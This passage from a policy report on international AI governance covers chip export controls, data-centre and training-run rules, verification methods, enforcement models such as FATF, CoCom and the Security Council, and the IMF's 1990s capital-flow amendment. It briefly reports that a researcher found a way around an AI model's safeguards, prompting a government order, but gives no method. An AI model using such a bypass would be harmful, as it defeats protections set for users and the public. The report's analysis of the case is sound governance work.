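American export controls are the closest thing to such a rule today. Before November 2026, exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote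 access to AI chips*.

A new rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close that gap. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the amount at about 750 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers chips already in place if the data centre later takes on such customers. Operators that served such customers before the rule came out have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the chips are for an American company that files monthly reports.

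The US government can tell a data centre in Malaysia which customers it may serve, because an operator that disobeys might not get any more chips. None of the international bodies proposed so far would have that power. An international body could use the same method if the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines agreed to supply only those who followed its rules.

The controls also depend on how hard one department tries to enforce them. House Democrats are asking for records that would show whether officials mishandled an investigation into Nvidia chips and a Singapore company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

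Chip rules cover a lot of harmless work, because the same chips are used for weather models, drug research and online shops. The November rule excludes systems that recommend products and posts to users, and officials will judge other applications case by case. An international body would need similar exclusions, and companies would lobby for each one.

### Data centres

A data-centre rule would require a permit, or at least a declaration, for every site above a certain size. Large sites are hard to hide, and satellites can detect the construction and the heat.

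It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, because climate simulations and financial models also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often regulators using power readings would mistake such work for AI training, and thinks they should have that figure before they rely on the method.

Small sites are the main gap in such a rule. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a rule has to cover small data centres too. They chose this assumption because it is pessimistic. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) also think, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that a ban on large runs would give cheats a reason to spread training across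 sites, and that even relatively small sites might need monitoring. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips.

A body that refused a permit for a cloud company's large new site would deny capacity to many customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. It could instead attach conditions to the permit, such as a limit on how many chips one developer may use at once, but it would then need to know what happens inside the site.

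Governments have done less to control data centres than chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Malaysia may soon go further. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

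### Training runs

A rule on training runs sets a threshold in FLOP and imposes duties, or a ban, on any run above it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Controlling training runs is the most precise of the four options, because it doesn't restrict a data centre's other customers or stop developers from running the models they already have. It is also the hardest to check. The EU relies on figures that developers report themselves, as the United States did under Biden's order, and Ansari found that neither had set up an independent technical way to verify them.

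Anyone with chips that the authority did not know about could avoid a limit on training compute. Even if developers reported their compute honestly, the count would capture only part of what makes a model capable, because they can improve a model after its main training run or let it compute for longer before it answers. The limit would also need regular revision because training gets cheaper over time. The EU can change its threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for doing so automatically.

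How much lawful work the rule catches depends almost entirely on the limit. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP affects a modest number of companies, while one of 10²² FLOP would also reach university laboratories, judging by what training runs of that size cost.

### What a spending threshold would miss

The cost of a training run follows from its size. At 40% of its full speed, as before, an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, then needs

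10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $2 million. The same method gives the cost of other runs:

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-hours | Rent at $2 to $3 an hour | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (approval needed under Scher and colleagues' agreement) | 7,000 | $14,000 to $21,000 | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ (banned above this level under their agreement) | 700,000 | $1.4 million to $2.1 million | 5 years |
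| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 7 million | $14 million to $21 million | 50 years |
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ (100,000 H100s for 100 days) | 240 million | $480 million to $720 million | 1,700 years |

A one-gigawatt data centre costs far more, roughly $40 billion for the whole site, though that estimate could easily be $10 billion too high or too low. The world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts when they amounted to 15 million H100-equivalents, so a one-gigawatt site could hold up to about 1.5 million. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the chips alone would cost over $46 billion. Newer chips do the same work for less, but the buildings and power supply add to the cost.

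The site therefore costs about 20,000 times as much as the 10²⁴ run. If the body reviewed every project with more than $1 billion of capital spending, it would easily catch the site, even if the owner only wanted to run existing models for customers. It would miss the $2 million run, and it would also miss the largest run in the table if the developer rented its chips, because rent is not capital spending. A threshold low enough to catch the $2 million run would also require the body to review supermarkets and car dealers.

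Whether this matters depends on what the body is for. If it only wants to slow the few companies at the frontier, a spending threshold would find most of them early, because a $40 billion site takes a long time to build. The threshold is close to useless if the body wants to stop every run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Even a visit to the large site would not show whether such a run had taken place. With all its chips on one job, the site could in theory finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about half an hour, and inspectors would count the same number of chips before and after.

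Chip thresholds have a milder version of this problem. A Chinese company may still rent 750 H100s without triggering the November rule, and those chips could complete the 10²⁴ run in 39 days. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the rule targets much larger training runs than Scher and colleagues do, but a body with their aims could not simply adopt the American threshold.

### The June 2026 order against two finished models

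In June 2026 the US government acted later in the chain, on two finished models. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, though HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used such controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the letter conveying it gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*,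 calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards from an Amazon researcher, and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that it was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

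The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a provision on military-intelligence users from listed countries but applied it to almost all foreigners. It is also unclear whether answering a question from abroad is an export, since the user never receives the model. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought the law did not yet cover it.

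A lawsuit followed on 23 June. Three days later, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). By 1 July, the government had relaxed the controls and Fable 5 was back online worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The pre-release review has since become more important but remains unclear. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order turned it into a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that by mid-October the government had still not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other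 governments.

For a treaty designer, the most useful fact about the order is its speed. It needed no inspectors or special hardware, because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Such an order would do little against a model that anyone can download, and it would come too late if training the model is itself dangerous. The June order also cut off a very large number of lawful users over a flaw that the company considered minor. Anthropic objected to how the government had decided, but said it still believed the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. An international body with clear criteria might therefore get more cooperation from companies than the June order did.

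### What inspectors can check now and what needs new hardware

Ansari sorted 20 methods of monitoring and control by how close they are to use. The ratings come from published research and official documents, so they show what engineers think is possible and not how a method would hold up against a hostile government. These are the ones that matter most for a treaty:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
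|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | How many chips a site has, and whether they stay there | Usable now, if the state lets inspectors in |
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but not for chips that a developer owns |
| Power monitoring | That a large computing site exists | Usable now as a rough check |
| Chip register | Who holds each chip | Needs engineering work but no new research |
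| Signal timing | Roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering work but no new research |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | Needs research, then years to spread |
| Cryptographic records of training | Whether a run matched what the developer declared | Needs research |
| Runs that start only when several governments approve them by code | That no large run began without consent | An idea without a prototype |

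Most verification methods that work today apply to chips and buildings, so a limit on the number of chips at a site is much easier to verify than a limit on training runs. In tests, software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but those tests assumed that the operator was not trying to hide anything.

Locating chips by signal timing would be cheap. A chip responds to a coded message from a trusted server, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would cost under $1 million over several years. The chip would need good protection against tampering for anyone to trust its response.

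Meters built into chips are the obvious tool for enforcing a FLOP limit, but they will take the longest to put in place. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and it would take about 4 more years for enough of the new chips to replace old ones. If work began in January 2027, metered chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. H100s already have counters that record their operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined government might well tamper with them.

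Add-on hardware could be faster. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. As of April 2026, Ansari still classed devices of this type as needing research.

The studies seem to disagree about what a treaty could verify today. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified now but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Much of the difference comes from how much access each study expects governments to allow. Scher and Thiergart would use physical access to make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues look for methods that intelligence agencies and armed forces could accept, which means proving what a chip did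 without revealing the secret information it processed. They propose special hardware in each data centre, plus a shared data centre that all sides have checked and trust.

Governments that wanted an agreement in 2027 would therefore have to accept foreign inspectors inside their data centres, and Scher and colleagues' draft starts with such inspections. Governments that refused could wait for better hardware, but Ansari warns that chip production may spread to more companies and countries over roughly the same years, which would make it harder to ensure that every new chip had a meter.

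## Choosing how the body's decisions bind and how breaches are punished

Members of an international body also have to choose the legal form of its decisions. A ceiling on the number of chips at a site could be advice, a duty on governments, or an order to a company, and the wording might be nearly the same in each case. Stronger forms usually take longer to create. The exception is a decision of the UN Security Council, which can bind every state within days if none of the five permanent members vetoes it.

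| Form | Legal basis | Time to create | Consequence of a breach | Working example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft standard with peer review | A resolution or declaration | About two years | Public criticism | UN human rights reviews |
| Soft standard with market penalties | A declaration by leaders | Months to found, a decade to gain force | A public listing, after which banks and investors pull back | Financial Action Task Force |
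| Treaty that obliges states | A treaty that each state ratifies | Two to 17 years | Loss of voting rights, limits on trade | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Treaty body that orders companies | A treaty that transfers the power | Two to three years among close partners | Fines, loss of a licence | European Central Bank |
| Security Council decision | Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Days or weeks | Sanctions and, in principle, force | Sanctions on North Korea |

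In the weakest arrangement, states agree on a standard and then review one another against it. The UN's human rights reviews, which the General Assembly set up in 2006 and which began in 2008, work this way. A state may accept a recommendation or merely take note of it. When the United States stayed away from its own review in November 2025, the other states had no penalty to apply. Bad publicity sometimes persuades a minister to change a law, but it is unlikely to stop a $40 billion data centre.

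### How the Financial Action Task Force lists a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body on which Trager models his AI proposal, adds a public list to peer review. No treaty stands behind it and its decisions bind nobody in law. Even so, its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, as Trager notes. The October 2024 text of the procedures that FATF follows sets out how a country gets onto the list and off it:

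1. Experts from other countries evaluate its laws and how well they work. FATF refers the country for review if, for example, it falls clearly short on 15 of the 40 recommendations, or if six of 11 measures of effectiveness come out low. Members can also nominate a country.
2. FATF decides whether the country matters enough to the financial system. It gives priority to its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). The least developed countries mostly escape, a change that FATF (2024) thought could halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the new round.
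3. The country normally gets a year to fix the problems.
4. A regional group of officials examines the results. If they are not satisfied, they draw up an action plan with deadlines and ask the government for a high-level political commitment to it.
5. The plenary, where all members meet, adopts the plan, and FATF publicly names the country as under increased monitoring. This is the "grey list".
6. The country reports on its progress, usually at every second plenary. If it misses most of its deadlines, FATF can ask members to make their banks check dealings with the country more closely, and can later call for countermeasures. The countries subject to such calls form the "black list".
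7. Once the country has finished its plan, a team of at least five people visits for about two days to confirm the reforms, and the plenary decides whether to remove it.

The October 2026 FATF plenary removed four countries from the grey list, leaving 18. It also warned Vietnam that it would consider next steps without tangible improvement by the next meeting, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

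Under an unusual FATF rule, a proposal that the regional group agrees on passes unless the plenary reaches a consensus to change it, so one friendly government can't easily rescue a country at the last stage. But if the group is split and the plenary can't settle the matter, nothing changes, and a new public statement always needs consensus. These limits give some protection to countries with powerful allies. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but had not listed Russia by the end of 2025, despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

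The United States has never been on the grey list either, though Turkey and South Africa, both FATF members, have. FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. The October plenary adopted a new evaluation of the United States, due for publication in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. That evaluation will show better than Monaco's case how such a body treats a member whose cooperation is essential.

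Monaco's case shows how much a small financial centre will do to satisfy FATF. Its parliament passed nine laws from January 2023 onward, starting well before FATF listed it in June 2024, and its financial intelligence unit grew from 20 to 80 staff, according to WebTimeMedias' *Monaco sort de la liste grise du GAFI* (2026). FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions by October 2024, and 85 of them had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. These counts show that governments changed laws and institutions, but not that money laundering fell.

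FATF's history supports Trager's view that states could found an AI standards body within months. But FATF did not publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000, eleven years after its founding, so an AI body with the same legal basis could also go years without a working penalty.

### What a listing costs

Grey-listing gets its force from how banks react, since it does not itself forbid any transaction. Trager explains that a bank that mishandles a risky client may face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollars. Many banks would rather leave the country than take that risk. The EU and Britain add legal force of their own. According to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), both use FATF's lists for their own purposes, and Monaco is still on the EU's separate list.

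The best-known estimate of the damage comes from two researchers at the IMF, Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. In simplified form, they estimated

capital inflow = β × listed + controls + country effect + error

where inflow is a percentage of quarterly GDP, "listed" equals 1 in the quarters around a listing and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect they wanted. The hard part was choosing the controls. A country with a falling credit rating may lose investors and also end up on the list, and without a control for the rating, the regression would blame the list for both.

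Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate controls, far too many for an ordinary regression. They narrowed these down with lasso, a regression method that penalizes large coefficients so that variables which explain little drop out. They used it first to select the variables that predict inflows, then to select those that predict listing. Finally, they ran an ordinary regression of inflows on listing and both sets of selected variables.

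The estimate of β was −7.6 (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −4.6), meaning that capital inflows fell by 7.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is about $1.9 billion less each quarter. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by roughly 3 to 3.6% of quarterly GDP.

The fall was 7.6% using a window of three quarters on each side of the announcement, but 4.8% using one quarter on each side. A wider window includes the reactions of investors who expected the listing, but also the effects of any other trouble the country was having. Listed quarters made up only about 0.7% of the data, though the result held when Kida and Paetzold rebalanced the sample.

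Kida and Paetzold cite earlier studies with mixed results. One, of 38 tax havens, found little systematic effect on bank flows. Another, using payment records, found a 7 to 10% drop in the number of payments sent to listed countries. The newest estimate, from Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Inter-American Development Bank, 2026), is much smaller than Kida and Paetzold's. It puts the fall in inflows at 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same country. Lagarda and Verastegui also tested for a sudden change at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After removal from the list, only 40 to 70% of the loss was recovered.

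Part of the gap arises because the two studies measure different effects. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing from what investors had already done during the evaluation, so their figures understate how much the whole process reduces inflows. The 7.6% figure probably overstates the effect of the listing itself. A designer can reasonably assume that this kind of listing reduces inflows, but the exact size of the reduction is too uncertain to rely on.

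Lagarda and Verastegui also found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. This weakens the case for an AI body copying the list, because most frontier AI companies are in the United States, whose currency makes FATF's lists work. Bond buyers would keep lending to Microsoft after an international listing unless their own regulators told them to stop. The same listing might work quite well against a middle-income country that wanted foreign money for its first large data centres.

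### CoCom

States can also coordinate much stricter controls without a treaty, as the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, did during the Cold War. From 1950 the United States and its allies met in Paris to agree on lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial technology that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom, which had 17 members by the end, could not issue binding orders, so each government applied the lists through its own export laws.

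CoCom's unanimity rule often made it stronger, although unanimity usually weakens a body. A member that wanted to sell a listed item needed every other member's consent, so a single objection kept the ban in place. A body for AI chips could use the same rule, blocking exports to outsiders unless all members agreed to an exception.

CoCom's members could still ignore the committee. In 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China that the United States wanted to keep, and other members followed. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controls that could make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom had no penalty for this, but in 1988 the US Congress banned Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from selling to the United States for three years. CoCom's discipline thus depended partly on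 the threat of losing access to the American market.

The committee closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the committee's members no longer agreed on whom to keep technology from. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with Russia as a member. Its members exchange information and agree on lists of goods and technologies to control, but none can veto another's sale.

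CoCom lasted forty-four years, a long time for an arrangement with no treaty, but it only restricted what its members sold to an adversary. It never asked them to hold back their own industries, and a similar group aimed at China would leave American developers free to build whatever they liked. If the group were instead aimed at dangerous AI itself, its members would have to keep agreeing that the AI was dangerous, even in years when nothing went wrong.

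### Treaties that bind states or companies

A treaty turns a standard into a legal duty, usually for governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention is close to what many AI proposals need, since its inspectors visit private chemical plants and each government must pass laws that bind its own companies. Diplomats in Geneva began work on it in 1980, and it took effect only in April 1997. The Montreal Protocol needed just nine months of formal talks and took effect within 16 months of its adoption, but it covered only a few chemicals, made by a small number of producers.

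Parties to the chemical weapons treaty can act against a fellow member. In April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights after investigators concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. The treaty therefore passes the first test of binding authority, though losing voting rights was a light penalty for a government that had gassed its own towns.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states deploy AI agents that carry out instructions except where an action would breach a designated treaty, which would reduce the need for punishment. Such agents might help governments keep promises about how they use AI, such as a ban on attacking power grids. They would do little to enforce a limit on compute, because the proposal leaves out agents that private companies deploy, and people can build a data centre without using an AI agent.

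A treaty body can also give orders to companies without waiting for a national law, as the European Coal and Steel Community did with steel firms. A current example is the European Central Bank, which has supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014. It grants and withdraws banking licences, and it can fine a bank up to 10% of its annual turnover. A fine that large would matter even to a frontier AI company. One with $400 billion in annual revenue could be fined $40 billion, about the price of a one-gigawatt data centre.

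Euro area leaders agreed on this arrangement in June 2012, and it took effect less than two and a half years later. They were in the middle of a banking crisis, and they already shared a currency, a body of law and a court that could hear the banks' appeals. The United States and China share none of these. American law is another obstacle. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not enforceable law inside the United States without an act of Congress. An order from an AI agency to a company in California would probably also need an act of Congress, which Congress could later repeal.

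### The Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can declare a situation a threat to peace and order every UN member to respond. It needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The threat does not have to be a war. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime. The Council could order states to license large data centres in the same way, but each state would still have to pass a law before its companies had to obey.

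Neither of the two leading AI powers could therefore face a Council order it opposed. But if they agreed, they could use the Council to bind almost everyone else, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues want for their US-China council. They would need Russia, Britain and France not to object, and any of the three might ask for something in return.

After the Council imposes sanctions, a single permanent member can still end its investigation of breaches, as Russia did with North Korea. The Council imposed its first nuclear sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country tested a bomb. In 2009 it added a panel of experts to investigate breaches, and it had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but the panel closed at the end of April. It had been looking into reports that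 Russia was buying North Korean weapons.

The sanctions stayed in force and still legally bind every state, but Russia ended the UN's independent source of evidence about who was breaking them. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October, but it has no UN mandate and a hostile government can easily dismiss its findings as partisan.

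Negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to prevent vetoes in the UN Security Council from blocking sanctions. The Council resolution endorsing the deal lifted earlier UN sanctions but let any participant in the deal report a serious breach. The sanctions would return thirty days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so a single veto would bring the sanctions back.

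Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, and a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay their return by six months failed a week later. Under the text of the resolution that created the snapback, the sanctions came back at the end of September. Russia and China called the move legally void, partly because they considered the Europeans in breach of the deal themselves, and said they would not apply the sanctions. China was already buying most of Iran's oil.

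The snapback worked as its drafters intended, but two of the most important states still ignored the result. Copying the mechanism can stop a large member from blocking a penalty, but it cannot make that member carry the penalty out. For AI, this weakness is most serious when the penalty depends on one supplier. For example, a chip embargo would fail without Taiwan, even if every other member obeyed.

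### Which penalties hurt a state that makes chips

Most AI proposals rely on refusing to supply something. How much this hurts depends on what the state can make for itself:

| Penalty | State that imports its chips | State that makes its own |
|---|---|---|
| No finished chips | Severe within a year or two | Slight, if its factories can meet demand |
| No chipmaking machines, parts or repairs | Slight | Serious, but slow |
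| No foreign cloud services | Immediate, if its developers rent abroad | Slight |
| No purchases of its AI products | Slight, if it sells few | Serious for a large exporter |
| A financial listing | Serious, if it needs foreign capital | Depends on who pays for its data centres |

A chip embargo quickly shrinks an importer's share of world compute because other countries keep adding chips. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing about as fast as chip sales do, the share of a state that received no new chips would halve in about nine months and fall to a sixteenth of its starting level in three years, even if none of its chips broke down.

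The United States and China don't fit neatly into either column. A chip embargo would hurt the United States only if Taiwan joined it, which is very unlikely. A boycott of American AI products looks more practical, because it doesn't need Taiwan's cooperation and would reduce the revenue that pays for the data centres. It would also hurt the buyers, many of whom have no comparable supplier.

China makes some of its own chips, but far too few, and would suffer from an effective embargo. But American export controls already impose most of that penalty, and the body cannot threaten China with what it already faces. The body could offer to relax the controls if China joined, and threaten to restore them after a breach. That would give China something to lose, but Washington would have to allow chip sales that it currently blocks.

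### Whether a commitment can be enforced

Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the US investment-review committee CFIUS, offers a useful test for any draft. By law, the agreements CFIUS makes with companies to reduce security risks must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026), Martin applied this standard to the White House accord and found that the accord compels nobody to do anything. In it, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt certain controls, and nobody can prove a breach of that wording. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly.

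The same test helps with treaty language. "Members should ensure that large training runs are safe" fails at every point. A version that might pass is "No company in a member state shall start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP until an inspector has confirmed its declared chip count in writing. If one does, all members shall stop chip deliveries to it within 30 days." An inspector can count the chips, and the penalty needs no further negotiation. The rule could pass the test and still be ineffective, because it would do nothing about a dangerous model that took less compute to train.

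Martin's other point is about money. Companies will slow down only if safety violations cost them more than racing ahead earns them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a similar argument about states: since perfect verification is impossible, a pact should make cheating detectable and costly enough that complying is the rational choice. Both conditions fit in one line:

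chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

If a company expects to gain $10 billion from a forbidden training run and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $40 billion to deter it. If better inspections raise the chance to 80%, the penalty need only exceed $12.5 billion. Spending more on inspectors therefore allows smaller penalties, which helps because members are often reluctant to impose severe ones. Even CFIUS, which has statutory authority, has been lenient with large companies. Its $60 million fine on T-Mobile in 2024 was less than a day of the company's revenue.

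The hypothetical Permit Agency's three-year chip ban may instead be too harsh to use. At current growth rates, it would cut a company's share of world compute to about a sixteenth of what it was, which a frontier developer would be unlikely to survive. A board of governments might well refuse to impose the ban for a late report or a miscounted rack of chips, and companies would soon notice. FATF's sequence of private warning, grey list and black list is easier to use because the early steps are mild enough for members to take.

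Fines won't deter a government that expects the winner of the AI race to gain a lasting military advantage, since no fine would outweigh that advantage. The only penalty likely to deter such a government is cutting off its compute before it finishes the forbidden project, which would deny it the advantage. Wagman would have states agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual jump in compute use, that trigger a slowdown or pause before anyone reaches a dangerous capability. That leaves a state less time to benefit from cheating, provided that states still agree on what the signs mean when they appear.

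## The IMF and OECD attempts to gain authority over capital flows, 1995 to 1998

The IMF has always had binding authority over its members' restrictions on some international payments. Under Article VIII of its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, a member may not restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports, without the IMF's approval. But Article VI lets members control cross-border investment and lending, and in 1956 the IMF's Executive Board decided that they could do so for any reason and without approval. Takagi and Chelsky (2005), in *The IMF's Approach to Capital Account Liberalization*, an evaluation for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, explain that the founders deliberately left capital flows outside the IMF's authority. John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White, who drew up the plans for the IMF, wanted to protect countries from speculative flows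 like those of the 1920s and 1930s.

Between 1995 and 1998, the IMF's management tried to extend the Fund's authority to capital flows. This is probably the closest any worldwide institution has come to binding authority over investment, although the management wanted to free capital, whereas an AI body would restrain it.

The IMF already had one narrow power to restrain capital flows. It cannot lend to a member to finance a large or sustained outflow of capital, and it can ask the member to impose controls to prevent one. A member that refuses can lose access to IMF loans, which is a serious threat to a country in a currency crisis but matters little to one that never borrows.

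The IMF's authority over current payments had also grown recently, which encouraged its management. In 1993 the IMF began to press every member that had not yet accepted Article VIII's obligations to do so. The number that had accepted rose from 74 to 138 in four years, and the newcomers included India, Russia and China, according to the IMF's official history of the decade. But about 40 countries had already removed most or all of their restrictions on current payments, so they were only promising not to bring them back, which is much easier than promising to remove them.

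### What the amendment would have changed

An amendment to the Articles needs the consent of members with 85% of the votes. The United States held more than 15%, so it could block any amendment by itself.

The IMF's lawyers planned to copy the rules on current payments and apply them to capital. Holder, in *Fund Jurisdiction Over Capital Movements*, set out the options in 1999, and the main ones were these:

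| Part of the treaty | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help to remove restrictions on current payments | Also help to liberalise capital movements in an orderly way |
| Obligation | No restrictions on current payments without approval; members may control capital | No new restrictions on capital without approval |
| Transition | Members may keep and adapt old restrictions on current payments | Members could keep and adapt old capital controls |
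| Approval of exceptions | The IMF may approve a restriction on current payments | The IMF could approve capital controls needed for bank safety, a balance-of-payments problem or national security |
| Enforcement | Persuasion, loan conditions and sanctions by the IMF | Probably the same |

If the IMF had only added the opening of capital markets to its purposes, it could have made opening a condition of its loans, but a country that did not borrow would have had no obligation to open its markets. To bind every member, the IMF needed jurisdiction, the legal authority to judge whether members are meeting an obligation and to enforce it.

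The obligation would also have had to reach further into national law than the existing rules on current payments, which cover only the payment. Under those rules, a government may ban an import, but if it allows the import, it must let the buyer pay for it. Holder argued that a similar rule for capital would achieve little, because most governments restrict the investment itself. The amendment would therefore have had to cover laws on who may lend to a company or buy its shares. Holder suggested that any official measure should count as a restriction if it put international transactions at a disadvantage to domestic ones. The current American rules on investment in Chinese AI companies would have met that definition, so the United States would have needed the IMF's approval for them.

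Most governments considered foreign purchases of companies and factories (inward direct investment) too sensitive to put under the IMF's new jurisdiction, and by the summer of 1997 most members of its Executive Board had agreed to exclude them. One option was to let the IMF's governors add them later by a special majority.

The IMF's plan would have given existing capital controls some protection. Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, explained the plan in a speech, *Capital Account Liberalization and the Role of the IMF* (Fischer, 1997). Members would eventually accept a duty to open their capital accounts fully, though the IMF had yet to define "fully". In the meantime, they could keep their controls under transitional arrangements that the IMF approved, and it might temporarily approve new ones in an emergency.

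The treaty was difficult to draft because it had to contain all of members' obligations from the start. The IMF's Board and governors may interpret and enforce those obligations but cannot create new ones. Holder expected members to want detailed criteria for exceptions before they signed, given how sensitive the subject was.

If members had ratified the amendment, the IMF could have refused a member permission to impose a control. It would have had no direct power over companies. Its first penalty, the loss of access to loans, would have worried Thailand far more than Germany. If a member kept breaking the rule, the IMF could then have taken away its voting rights and eventually forced it to leave, as it did with Czechoslovakia in 1954.

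### From the fall of the baht to the Board's refusal

The Executive Board, whose 24 directors represent all the members, first discussed an amendment in July 1995. The American director, Karin Lissakers, pushed hardest for it. Most other directors were sceptical, especially those from developing countries, and the Board concluded that the IMF's existing powers were adequate.

By February 1997 the directors were ready to recommend some amendment, but several did not want the IMF to have jurisdiction. Canada's director, Thomas Bernes, suggested that the OECD or the World Trade Organization (WTO) might be better placed to write rules. Belgium's Willy Kiekens said his government was not convinced that the IMF should decide whether a country still needed its controls. In April the Interim Committee, the group of ministers that guided the IMF, asked for the key elements of an amendment by its September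 meeting in Hong Kong.

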